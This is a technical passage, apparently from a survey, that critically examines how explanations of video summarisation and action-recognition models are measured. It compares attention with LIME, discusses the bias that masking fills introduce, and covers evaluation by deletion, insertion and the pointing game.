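Suppose four frames score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and hiding part of the video lowers the first score to 0.3. Two of the six pairs of frames change order, so τ is 0.33. If hiding it halved all four scores, τ would be 1, because the order would stay the same.

Three measures use this comparison:

- Discoverability+ is τ after hiding the parts that the explanation ranks highest. A low value is good, because it means that hiding them changed the ranking of the frames.
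- Discoverability− is τ after hiding the parts that the explanation ranks lowest. A high value is good.
- Sanity Violation is the share of comparisons in which hiding a top-ranked part fails to change the output more than hiding a bottom-ranked one. Zero is the best result, and random labels would give about 0.5.

Tsigos and colleagues hide the top three and bottom three parts both separately and cumulatively. The cumulative version resembles a deletion test that stops after three parts.

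In the preprint, Tsigos and colleagues write that a higher Discoverability+ is better, but the arrows in their tables mark lower values as better. The arrows are correct because τ measures similarity, so a low value means a strong influence. The text of the journal version matches the arrows. The mistake may come from the 2022 paper, where Apostolidis and colleagues also define the change in output as τ but treat high values of Discoverability+ as good. Their reported values make sense only as a distance, such as $1-\tau$.

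The test also favours long fragments. Suppose a fragment makes up a share $p$ of the video, and hiding it moves its frames from the top of the ranking to the bottom without changing the order of the other frames. The pairs that reverse have one frame inside the fragment and one outside, so τ falls to about $1 - 4p(1-p)$. For a shot lasting a tenth of the video, this is 0.64. A low τ can therefore mean that the summariser rated the hidden shot highly, that the shot influenced the scores of other shots, or both. An editor would probably want to know which, and leaving the hidden frames out of the comparison would isolate the effect on the rest of the video.

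### Attention beats LIME on fragments

The table shows the results when Tsigos and colleagues hid only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked fragment of each video.

| Dataset and method | Discoverability+ (lower is better) | Discoverability− (higher is better) | Sanity Violation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumMe, attention | 0.568 | 0.971 | 0.063 |
| SumMe, LIME | 0.747 | 0.886 | 0.438 |
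| TVSum, attention | 0.579 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| TVSum, LIME | 0.798 | 0.952 | 0.298 |

Attention did better than LIME on every measure. The Sanity Violation figures are consistent with tests on 16 SumMe videos and 47 TVSum videos. If those counts are right, attention put the two fragments in the wrong order in one SumMe video and no TVSum videos, while LIME did so in seven SumMe videos and 14 TVSum videos. The TVSum difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the SumMe result is less certain. Equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven 3 per cent of the time if LIME also failed on the video where attention failed, or 7 per cent if it didn't.

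Attention was better mainly at finding the single most influential fragment. In a smaller set of TVSum videos, hiding attention's top fragment reduced τ to 0.561, but hiding its second-ranked fragment alone only reduced it to 0.967. Hiding LIME's second-ranked fragment reduced τ more, to 0.909. Attention also put the second-highest and second-lowest fragments in the wrong order in a third of these videos, about as often as LIME did. An editor who sees three highlighted fragments should therefore trust the first more than the other two.

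The comparison also somewhat favoured attention, because Tsigos and colleagues used the best of five attention-based scores that Apostolidis and colleagues had already tested. The earlier tests used the same summariser, the same two datasets and an earlier version of the same measures. Not all forms of attention weights are reliable. When black frames replaced single fragments on TVSum, the plain weights had a Sanity Violation of 0.16, while the three versions that included gradients had 0.96.

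The choice of black frames helped too. Apostolidis and colleagues altered the input in five ways, and the plain attention weights had very different violation rates on SumMe:

| What happens to the fragment | Sanity Violation on SumMe | Sanity Violation on TVSum |
|---|---|---|
| Black frames replace it | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| White frames replace it | 0.280 | 0.140 |
| Features from other frames replace half of its own | 0.400 | 0.280 |
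| The attention weights for it become zero | 0.440 | 0.300 |
| The program cuts it out completely | 0.520 | 0.160 |

On SumMe, the weights did far better with black frames than with any other alteration, and no better than chance when the fragment was cut out. All three gradient versions beat the weights when the fragment was cut out, with rates between 0.16 and 0.28. The TVSum results varied less. Tsigos and colleagues used only black frames, so their SumMe comparison might have been different if they had filled the fragment with something else.

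### Why LIME may have lost

Tsigos and colleagues don't investigate why LIME did worse. One likely reason is that its regression predicts how high the scores are, while the test measures changes in their order. If hiding a fragment lowered the scores of all the other frames by the same amount, the fragment would get a large coefficient, but τ would barely change. If hiding it raised half of the scores and lowered the other half by the same amount, the average would stay the same and the coefficient would be close to zero, although the ranking might change completely. This applies whether the regression used the average over the whole video or over each fragment.

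Negative coefficients may be another reason. A fragment with a strongly negative coefficient lowers the summariser's scores when it is visible, so hiding it can change the output a great deal. But sorting the fragments from the highest coefficient to the lowest puts this one at the bottom, the position meant for the least influential fragment in the test. The fragments with hardly any influence have coefficients near zero, so they land in the middle. Tsigos and colleagues describe ranking the fragments by their coefficients and don't mention ignoring the sign.

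Their results fit this explanation. On the smaller set of SumMe videos, hiding the fragment that LIME ranked last reduced τ to 0.802, while hiding the second-last and third-last left it at 0.966 and 0.918 respectively. The last-ranked fragment also had more effect than the top-ranked one, which reduced τ only to 0.879. Tsigos and colleagues note that LIME's bottom fragment has a surprisingly large effect but don't connect this with negative coefficients. These averages probably come from only five videos, though the same tendency appears more weakly on TVSum.

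Both explanations would be easy to check with the existing data. Sorting the fragments by the absolute value of their coefficients would show whether negative coefficients caused the problem. Fitting the regression to the τ of each altered video would remove the mismatch between the average and the ranking. If LIME still did worse after both changes, the cause might be that it is fitted to videos with many black fragments, while the test hides at most three.

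Tsigos and colleagues reply that LIME is still the only option when a user has no access to the summariser's internals. This is true of the two methods they compare, but leave-one-out, with τ as the measure of change, would also work without that access. For ten fragments, it takes 11 runs, while LIME takes 20,000. Neither attention nor LIME could beat it on the one-fragment test, because it measures the same thing as the test. For the same reason, a top score would not be independent evidence that leave-one-out is a good method. LIME could still be useful for finding fragments that matter only in combination, but hiding one fragment at a time doesn't test for this.

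### Object explanations on SumMe are worse than chance

All of the object scores come from LIME. The methods in the second column of the table only chose which fragments to examine.

| Dataset | Who chose the fragments | Discoverability+ | Discoverability− | Sanity Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumMe | Attention | 0.969 | 0.949 | 0.694 |
| SumMe | LIME | 0.941 | 0.910 | 0.603 |
| SumMe | The summariser | 0.894 | 0.990 | 0.397 |
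| TVSum | Attention | 0.954 | 0.989 | 0.211 |
| TVSum | LIME | 0.949 | 0.987 | 0.162 |
| TVSum | The summariser | 0.772 | 0.996 | 0.195 |

On SumMe, in fragments chosen by attention or LIME, hiding the objects marked as most influential changed the ranking less on average than hiding those marked as least influential. The Sanity Violation rates were 0.694 and 0.603, worse than the 0.5 that random labels would give. On the smaller set of SumMe videos, all eight rates for second and third objects, and for objects hidden together, were also above 0.5. Bad luck could explain an occasional rate above 0.5, but noise alone would be expected to push the rates towards 0.5.

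Negative coefficients could also produce this pattern. If hiding a house makes the summariser rate the rest of the shot more highly, the house has a strong influence but appears in red as the least influential object. Ties could also raise the violation rate, because the test counts a violation when two objects have exactly the same effect, but ties can't explain why the averages are in the wrong order too.

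The results on TVSum were much better. Hiding the top object changed the ranking more than hiding the bottom one in about four out of five cases. The changes were small (τ was about 0.95) because blacking out one object in one fragment leaves most of the video unchanged.

For the fragments in the summary, Tsigos and colleagues computed τ only from the frames in those fragments, so the rest of the video couldn't hide the effect. This makes the Discoverability values in these rows hard to compare with the others, but it brings the test closer to the regression, which predicts the average importance within a single fragment. Under these conditions, the violation rate was lower on SumMe, at 0.397, but about the same on TVSum.

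The largest object effect in the study also comes from these fragments. On TVSum, hiding the three top objects together reduced τ to −0.184, meaning that slightly more pairs of frames reversed their order than kept it. Hiding the three bottom objects left τ at 0.841. On SumMe, τ was 0.881 after hiding the top objects and 0.715 after hiding the bottom ones, so the supposedly least influential objects had the larger effect. The TVSum results therefore reasonably support the conclusion that the framework can identify the most and least influential objects, but the SumMe results don't. Hiding larger objects also blacks out more of the frame, so even the good results don't show that the summariser responded to what the objects were rather than to how much of the frame was hidden.

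### Leaves, a truck and a motorcycle show

The published examples look more convincing than these figures. In one, the summary of a SumMe video called "Kids playing in leaves" shows children playing near a truck. In the fragments that attention selected, the object explanation marks the truck and the children as most influential, and the house and the yard as least influential. In the fragments from the summary, the truck is again most influential and the house least, but the yard now appears to matter. Tsigos and colleagues conclude that the explanation helps show why the summariser chose these scenes and left out others, including shots of a parked black car and a woman.

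The first half of that conclusion is plausible, though it rests on object scores from the dataset where those scores did worst. The second half doesn't follow, because hiding the truck shows how the truck affects the scores in its own shot and perhaps elsewhere, not why the shot of the car scored low. To find that out, an editor would have to alter the shot of the car, or hide other shots, and see whether the car shot's score rises.

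The explanations also appear to depend on how the video is divided. Both papers analyse a TVSum video called "Smage Bros. Motorcycle Stunt Show". Apostolidis and colleagues divided it into ten-second fragments and found that the attention weights were highest for the riders' tricks and lower for the interview and the programme's logo. In the 2024 explanation, which uses shots or parts of shots, the interview is one of the three most influential fragments. Both explanations seem reasonable to a person watching the video, but they suggest different answers to an editor who asks whether the interview affected the summary. The most obvious difference between the two analyses is how they divide the video, though the papers might also have used different trained versions of CA-SUM.

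### Turning the explanation into text

An editor who sees the highlighted fragments must still work out what they have in common. *An Experimental Study on Generating Plausible Textual Explanations for Video Summarization* extends the framework by giving the fragments to LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images and videos in words. The study leaves out the object explanations because LLaVA-OneVision's training data did not include pictures with coloured masks.

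The study's main question is whether the most faithful explanations are also the most plausible. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on, and plausible if it looks reasonable to people. The study cites a classifier that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark in the corner. A heat map that highlighted the watermark was faithful, since removing the watermark changed the classification, but it was not plausible, because people would not expect a watermark to identify a horse.

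The study uses Discoverability+ to measure faithfulness. For plausibility, it compares two descriptions, one of the fragments in the explanation and one of the summary. LLaVA-OneVision writes both in three sentences and is instructed to leave out background details. Two language models, SBERT and SimCSE, convert each description into a vector, and the cosine similarity of the vectors is the plausibility score. A score near 1 means the descriptions have very similar meanings.

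| Explanation | Discoverability+, attention / LIME | Plausibility by SBERT, attention / LIME | Plausibility by SimCSE, attention / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumMe, one fragment | 0.579 / 0.787 | 0.713 / 0.729 | 0.676 / 0.712 |
| TVSum, one fragment | 0.565 / 0.807 | 0.535 / 0.593 | 0.532 / 0.577 |
| TVSum, three fragments described together | 0.483 / 0.615 | 0.617 / 0.588 | 0.624 / 0.589 |
| TVSum, three fragments described separately, then summarised | 0.483 / 0.615 | 0.626 / 0.622 | 0.630 / 0.629 |

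With one fragment, attention was more faithful but LIME was more plausible, on both datasets and with both language models, so higher faithfulness did not mean higher plausibility. With three fragments, attention was both more faithful and more plausible. This change is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from TVSum alone and attention's lead in plausibility shrinks to 0.004 with SBERT and 0.001 with SimCSE when LLaVA-OneVision describes the fragments separately. The one-fragment and three-fragment results also use different sets of TVSum videos, so they don't show how much adding two fragments helps.

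No people rated the explanations. The plausibility score measures how closely an explanation resembles the summary, so an explanation that repeated the summary would get a nearly perfect score without revealing anything about the summariser. An explanation can also score low because it is informative. In a TVSum video about beekeeping, the summary concentrates on the hive, while two of the three fragments in the attention explanation show the beekeeper. That explanation got a low plausibility score, but if the shots of the beekeeper did influence the ranking, an editor could not have learned this from the summary.

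This way of measuring plausibility may also explain LIME's advantage with one fragment. Hiding a fragment with high importance scores tends to lower the video's average score, so LIME's regression is likely to give that fragment a large coefficient. The summariser also puts these fragments in the summary. Predicting the average could therefore make LIME's explanations both less faithful and more plausible. The study doesn't test this, but a simple first test would be to count how often each method's top fragment appears in the summary.

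The text is also weak as an explanation because LLaVA-OneVision describes what is prominent in a fragment, whether or not the summariser responded to it. If CA-SUM rated a cooking scene highly because of the bright kitchen behind the cook, the description would probably mention the cook and the sandwich, and the instruction to omit background details would discourage any mention of the kitchen. An editor would then read a fluent description that left out the reason for the scene's score.

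## What does hiding part of a video do besides removing information?

Tsigos and colleagues hid each fragment or object behind black pixels. This removed content, but it also added black frames and black silhouettes. If a summariser ranks the frames differently after a shot is blacked out, the cause may be the loss of the shot's content or the addition of a long black stretch, which its training videos rarely contained.

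This is the main objection to explaining models by altering their input. A masked video is often an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may say little about how the model behaves in normal use. Let $g$ be the output that the model would give if it could simply ignore the hidden part. The measured drop then has two components:

$$f(x) - f(x_m) = \bigl[f(x) - g\bigr] + \bigl[g - f(x_m)\bigr].$$

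The first bracket is the effect of losing the evidence, and the second is the model's reaction to the fill. Greying out the basketball lowered the probability of "basketball dunk" by 0.35. If $g$ were 0.65, the lost evidence would account for 0.25 of that drop and the reaction to the grey disc for 0.10. But the disc might also help the model guess that a ball was there. If $g$ were 0.40, losing the evidence would lower the probability by 0.50, and the disc would offset 0.15 of that drop. Most models can't ignore part of their input, so we can't observe $g$ directly.

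### Evidence from photographs and text

A model can react very strongly to the fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new copies of the network on photographs altered in the same way, which reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still held enough information for a fairly good classifier, so lost information alone can't explain the first network's drop in accuracy.

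Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this kind of distortion missingness bias. When they blacked out half of each photograph in small square patches, ResNet-50's predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of the mask. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

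This bias also affected LIME. When Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions using eight different fill colours, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than random selections would. Blacking out LIME's top regions changed the predictions about as quickly as blacking out random ones. The black fill disturbed this test as well, so the result doesn't prove that LIME's scores were worthless. The bias was weaker with very large patches, so it may also be weaker when users hide whole shots or objects. But video versions of LIME and RISE usually hide about half of some 200 regions at once, which is close to the conditions of this experiment.

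Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual form of the objection is too weak. For a given trained model, they say, the cause of the drop is certain, because someone replaced the features and the output changed. Asking what the model would have done if the fill had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

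Their own objection is that the scores mislead readers, who expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On unfamiliar inputs, the output depends much more on the model's random initial weights and the designer's settings. Their example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a special mask symbol and compares the outputs. If the symbol never appeared in training, the training data didn't determine the model's output for it, yet every score depends on that output.

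The same problem can arise with a video in which every frame is grey. If the model's output for that video is largely an accident of training, that accident also affects the total that Shapley values divide among the fragments.

### Colours, edges and the shape of the hole

A flat patch adds an unfamiliar colour, and its border creates edges that weren't in the scene. The patch's shape can matter as much as its colour, because the outline of a hidden object can help a network name it. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) separates these influences by comparing masks that follow the outlines of objects in photographs with broken-up masks whose shape carries little information. Layer masking, which applies the mask inside the network as well as to the picture, depended least on the outline, but it needs access to the network's internals.

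Hiding a tracked dancer leaves a dancer-shaped hole in the video, and the hole's outline can still reveal what was removed. A moving outline probably reveals more than a still one. The dancer's pixels could get a low score because the hole conveys much of the same information. Covering the dancer with a rectangle would hide the outline, but it would hide some of the surroundings too. A network might also associate the rectangle with a class such as "crate".

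The position of a mask can leak information too. If objects of one class usually appear on the left and those of another on the right, a mask that covers an object reveals its class through its location, even if none of the object's pixels remain. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that leaks of this kind can greatly distort the scores researchers use to compare explanations. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds an evaluation designed to reduce them.

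### False motion and frozen motion

In video, a mask can also create movement. Gaya-Morey and colleagues divide each frame into 7 by 7 cells and the video into four stretches of time, so a random mask changes at the start of each new stretch. About half of the 49 cells then switch between visible and hidden at the same instant. A network that responds to motion receives a burst of appearing and vanishing patches unrelated to the action.

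Keeping the mask in one place avoids the flicker, but a ball that flies behind it disappears and then reappears on the other side. Moving the mask with the ball keeps the ball hidden but reveals its path. The score for an object track therefore can't show what the model would do without the ball's movement, because the moving grey disc preserves much of that movement.

Blanking whole frames adds flashes to the video. *PISCO* (2026), a paper on inserting objects into videos, reports that blank frames are out of distribution for encoders that compress video over time. The generated videos then flicker, show wrong colours and contain incomplete objects. An action classifier is a different kind of network, but it may also combine neighbouring frames from an early layer onwards. If so, a blank frame can affect how it processes the visible frames on either side.

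Repeating a frame avoids the flash, but it removes the motion from the replaced frames and adds a jump after them. If frame 4 replaces frames 5 to 8, the ball hangs in the air and then covers five frames' worth of movement in one step at frame 9. Price and Damen warn that sequences with duplicated frames can produce uncharacteristic responses, which is one reason they explain models that accept clips of any length.

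Some experiments break motion on purpose. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) proposes seven perturbations for video object detectors, including hiding every second frame, shuffling the order and adding redundant frames. It predicts that redundant frames will harm motion-sensitive models more than models that rely on appearance. That prediction is reasonable, but a drop in performance after hiding every second frame is hard to interpret. The model may need continuous motion, or the average-coloured frames between the real ones may disrupt it.

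### What the fills remove, keep and add

| Fill | What it removes | What it keeps | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | All detail in the hidden part | The outline and path of a hidden object | Hard edges, an unfamiliar colour, flashes |
| Mean colour | All detail in the hidden part | The outline, and roughly the overall brightness | A flat patch with edges |
| Blur | Fine detail and texture | Broad shapes, colours and much of the movement | An area that looks out of focus |
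| Repeated frame | Movement, and anything visible only in the hidden frames | A complete, sharp picture | A pause followed by a jump |
| Interpolation | The actual course of the movement | Traces of the frames on both sides | Ghost images, such as two faint balls |
| Inpainting | The object's own pixels | The background, and often the object's effects | Invented content, possibly including the hidden evidence |

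Gaya-Morey and colleagues chose to hide regions of the video with Gaussian blur. Filling them with one colour, such as black, disturbed the video so much that the networks could fail to recognise the action whichever region was hidden. Blurred pixels come from the video itself, so they stay closer to what a network normally receives. They also softened the borders of the masks, because hard edges could look like new shapes. The published results for all six of their adapted methods use blur, so readers can't tell how much it improved the scores.

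Blur hides too little. Jain and colleagues blurred entire photographs and could still roughly tell what many of them showed. The blur reduced missingness bias in their convolutional networks but did not remove it. In a video, a blurred basketball is still visible as an orange smudge moving toward the rim. If a model recognises dunks from that movement, its output may barely change, and the ball then gets a low score even though the model relies on it.

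*Disentangling Where and When* (2026) therefore blurs regions to test appearance and replaces frames with the nearest visible one to test motion. It always copies a single whole frame, because blending several leaves ghost images, and it rejects shuffling because that creates false trajectories. Using separate fills is sensible because no fill in the table removes both an object's appearance and its movement without adding something else.

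### How much do different frame fills disturb a model?

Wijayasingha compared five ways of replacing hidden frames in the study of sufficient frame subsets. One measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class probabilities before and after the replacement. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_c P_c \ln\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac12\sum_c Q_c \ln\frac{Q_c}{M_c}.$$

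It is zero when the probabilities are identical. The other measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each clip. The table gives both in units of $10^{-4}$.

| Replacement for a hidden frame | UCF101, JS | UCF101, MMD | Something-Something v2, JS | Something-Something v2, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier visible frame | 3.6 | 0.04 | 107.6 | 12.3 |
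| Later visible frame | 3.7 | 0.04 | 116.3 | 14.2 |
| Interpolation | 4.2 | 0.13 | 143.6 | 20.6 |
| Black | 10.6 | 5.09 | 189.7 | 19.9 |
| Average of visible frames | 10.9 | 5.59 | 187.4 | 20.5 |

Repeating an earlier frame changed the class probabilities least on both datasets. The divergence it caused was 34 per cent of that caused by black on UCF101 and 57 per cent on Something-Something v2. Interpolation did almost as well as repetition on UCF101 but much worse on Something-Something v2, perhaps because ghost images matter more when the action depends on how objects move.

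Even the best fill changed the output about thirty times as much on Something-Something v2 as on UCF101. With two classes, a divergence of 100 corresponds to a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.80, and a divergence of 5 to a fall from 0.90 to 0.88. These examples are only a rough guide to scale, because a few clips with very large changes could produce the same average as many clips with moderate ones. The preprint also doesn't state how many frames were hidden in each clip.

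Freezing frames may do more damage when a model depends on motion, but the difference in results could have other causes. The UCF101 figures come from the convolutional network MC3-18 and the others from the transformer V-JEPA 2, so the choice of network could explain some of the difference. Lost evidence could explain more of it. MC3-18 could usually recognise a UCF101 action from a single frame, so the visible frames often still contained everything it needed. In a Something-Something clip, the hidden frames may have contained the only evidence of how the action ended.

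A second comparison, in *MoCKEFA*, casts further doubt on the size of the gap. After the method had reduced each clip to its essential frames, Wijayasingha removed one random group of those frames and compared the embeddings. Repeated frames again disturbed the network less than black ones. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, repetition caused about three times as much change on UCF101 as on Something-Something v2, but measured by the straight-line distance between embeddings, it caused about a third more on Something-Something v2. The evidence is therefore consistent that repeated frames disturb these models less than black ones, but not that motion-dependent datasets suffer far more.

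### Is the smallest change the best?

In these comparisons, a fill counts as good if it changes the output only a little. By that standard, the best fill would be the hidden frame itself, which changes nothing. Using a copy of the previous frame comes close to this. If frames 7 and 8 both show the ball in the rim, replacing frame 8 with frame 7 leaves the evidence visible.

How much a repeated frame reveals about the frame it replaces depends on how densely the model samples the video. Successive frames of a UCF101 clip are only 0.04 seconds apart, so if a model uses successive frames, the repeated frame can reveal almost everything. If a model takes 16 frames spread evenly over an average clip, they are about 0.45 seconds apart, long enough for a ball to pass through a rim, and the repeated frame can reveal rather little.

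A good fill should leave the output almost unchanged when it hides something the model doesn't use, and change it when it hides something the model relies on. Wijayasingha's comparisons can't distinguish a fill that meets both conditions from one that leaks. A user can roughly check the first condition by hiding a control region. Suppose a grey disc of the same size follows a parallel path over the crowd, and the probability of "basketball dunk" falls from 0.90 to 0.82. A moving grey disc can then lower the probability by 0.08 without covering the ball, which leaves about 0.27 of the 0.35 drop attributed to the ball. This is only an estimate, because the disc may disturb the model more near the rim than over the crowd. Gaya-Morey and colleagues similarly suggest measuring how well a model withstands random perturbations and taking that into account when testing explanations.

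### Training a model on masked inputs

One remedy is to make masked inputs familiar to the network through training. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every training and test picture, then trains new networks on the altered pictures. They showed its value on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the useless features first, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the useful features.

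ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered image datasets and trained each network five times to allow for chance. ROAR also tests a new network instead of the one that needs explaining, and the new network may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in the resulting scores, related to how blurred the attribution maps are, so retraining doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

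Hase and colleagues instead train the model in use on masked inputs. In each batch, they add a copy of every text with 50 to 95 per cent of its words hidden at random, and keep the correct label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. The explanation then describes the model in use, but only its developer can train it this way.

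The training also made it harder to find small sets of words that seemed to determine a prediction. Hase and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs pushing a model towards extreme confidence, which lets a search find masks that appear decisive. The same risk applies to searches for sufficient frame subsets, including the one that sharply raised V-JEPA 2's probability for the pretended action.

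Some video encoders are trained on partly hidden videos. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested four of them with a moving grey block, frozen frames and blanked blocks of space and time. V-JEPA 2.1 kept the highest accuracy under all three. The paper attributes this mainly to training the encoder to predict internal representations instead of raw pixels, and not to the masking itself, so training on masked videos may not be enough to make a model robust. A robust model can also infer a hidden ball from the players and the rim, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model ignores the ball when it is visible.

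### Generating the missing content

Instead of leaving a grey patch, a video generator could fill the hidden part with realistic content. In theory, one would generate many versions that fit the visible part and average the model's output over them. This gives $g$ a precise meaning, as the average output over all plausible content for the hidden part.

A generator that fills the hidden region with plausible content may put the evidence back. If a player is leaping at the rim with an arm outstretched, a good generator will probably draw a ball in his hand. Wijayasingha rejects generated frames for this reason, and because many generators need a lot of computation. A score based on generated frames is still meaningful, but it measures how much the real ball adds to what the rest of the picture already implies, so a user who wants to know whether the model uses the ball could easily misread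 it.

Generated content is not always more familiar to the model either. When Hase and colleagues averaged over words proposed by a language model, accuracy was regularly more than ten points lower than with the best simple replacement. Video generators may do better or worse, but a fill that looks natural to people can still disturb a classifier.

### Letting the model skip what is missing

The most direct solution is to use a model that can leave out the hidden part. Transformers can do this because they divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the hidden patches from a vision transformer. Its predictions stayed much more stable than ResNet-50's, and when they changed, the new class was usually related to the original one. The transformer was also less biased than ResNet-50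 when black patches replaced the hidden ones, though deleting the tokens worked better.

Deleting tokens also stopped LIME's explanations from varying with fill colour, but this was guaranteed because nothing was filled in. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest gave better evidence. The transformer's predictions changed faster when the regions came from its own explanation than when they were random or came from an explanation made for ResNet-50. When regions were blacked out for ResNet-50, the choice of regions had made little difference.

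These results concern photographs, and the method's limits would also apply to video. Patches don't follow the outlines of objects, so Jain and colleagues deleted every token that touched a hidden area, which removed slightly more than they intended. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the shape of the gap may still reveal the object. The most important limit is that the user must be able to change what happens inside the model, which commercial interfaces rarely allow.

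*PISCO* combines filling with deletion. It copies the nearest available frame into each gap so that the encoder receives a natural-looking clip, then masks the copied frames' tokens to mark the real content for later layers. An explanation method could do the same, but if the encoder mixes neighbouring frames, the copies could still influence the remaining tokens.

Users who can't change the model can correct its outputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes MCal, a linear adjustment to the logits, or raw class scores. If black patches shift every prediction towards "crossword puzzle", the correction can reverse the shift. The adjustment takes little compute and works with any type of model, although according to the paper some models may need more than a linear correction. It requires scores for all the classes, so it can't help a user who receives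 only the top label. It also corrects only missingness bias, so a ball that remains recognisable through the blur would still get too low a score.

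## How can an attribution be tested when the right answer is unknown?

A correction such as MCal changes an attribution's scores, but someone still has to check whether the new scores describe the model better. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained video network relies on, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They alter parts of the video in order of their scores, compare the heat map with a box that a person drew, or ask people whether the map looks reasonable. These tests often favour different methods.

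### Deletion, insertion and average drop

Suppose we divide the basketball clip into five regions of equal size and rank them by their scores. The deletion test hides the regions one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability of "basketball dunk" each time. The insertion test starts with the fill covering the whole clip and reveals the regions in the same order.

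| Regions hidden or revealed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ranked order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Deletion, average random order | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Insertion, ranked order | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Insertion, average random order | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The result of each test is the area under its curve. If $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $L$ steps, the area is

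$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

The ranked order scores 0.315 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.691 on insertion, where higher is better. A random order scores 0.485 on both. The two random scores are equal because hiding two random regions leaves the same kind of clip as revealing three. The ranking therefore beats chance by 0.170 on deletion and 0.206 on insertion, and these margins are more informative than the areas themselves.

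Random baselines differ widely between experiments. In Wijayasingha's insertion test on UCF101, a random order of frames scored 0.657 with the network MC3-18. In Li and colleagues' test on a subset of the same dataset, which revealed small patches of pixels instead, a random order scored 0.21 with R(2+1)D. An insertion score of 0.70 would be slightly better than chance in the first experiment and far better in the second. The baselines probably differ because MC3-18 could usually name the action from a single whole frame, while scattered patches show very little of the scene.

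The later part of each curve is less reliable. In the example, ranked and random deletion differ by 0.30 after two regions but by only 0.10 after four, when the fill covers most of the clip. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025), which explains models that describe images in words, reports both tests only for the top 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the picture, because large masks and unfamiliar fills can dominate the result beyond that point.

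Deletion and insertion can also rank explanations differently. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found this for image segmentation models, and found that insertion tended to favour broader maps. It uses insertion as a complementary check and doesn't rank methods by it alone.

Average drop measures what share of the output the model loses when only the highlighted part of the video remains. If $x_i$ is the original video and $x_i^E$ the copy that keeps only the highlighted part, the average drop over $N$ videos is

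$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max\bigl(0,\,f(x_i)-f(x_i^E)\bigr)}{f(x_i)}.$$

Average drop counts a fall from 0.90 to 0.81 as 10 per cent and a rise as zero. Wijayasingha used the same relative drop to decide whether a set of frames was sufficient. Lower values are better, but a map that highlights the entire video scores zero, so the measure needs a limit on how much the map may highlight.

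### Comparing the map with a labelled box

Some datasets include boxes that people drew around the actor or object in each frame. The pointing game records a hit when the highest-scoring point of the map falls inside the box, and reports the percentage of hits. Overlap compares the whole highlighted region $A$ with the box $B$, usually as intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

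The same map can score well on the pointing game and poorly on overlap. Suppose a player's box covers 2,400 pixels and the map highlights only the ball, which covers 100 pixels inside the box. The map passes the pointing game but covers about 4 per cent of the box.

The pointing game needs a chance baseline too. Li and colleagues counted a hit if the highest point lay within 7 pixels of the box, in frames of 112 by 112 pixels. A box of 40 by 60 pixels covers 19 per cent of such a frame. With the tolerance added, a random point would score a hit about 32 per cent of the time, provided the box isn't near the edge. A map that always marked the centre could do better, because people usually film the action in the middle of the picture. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) test a new method for explaining video models and include both controls, one random and one that marks the centre,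 neither of which uses the content of the video.

A method that easily beats these controls may still have found only the actor. In the pointing game, a cricket clip from UCF101 counts as a failure for several methods because they gave their highest scores to the wicket, which is outside the bowler's box. But the box shows where a person would look for the bowling action, and the network may have recognised cricket from the wicket. If so, the methods were right to highlight it, and a map centred on the bowler would have scored well despite being wrong. One could test this by hiding the wicket and leaving the bowler visible, then doing the reverse.

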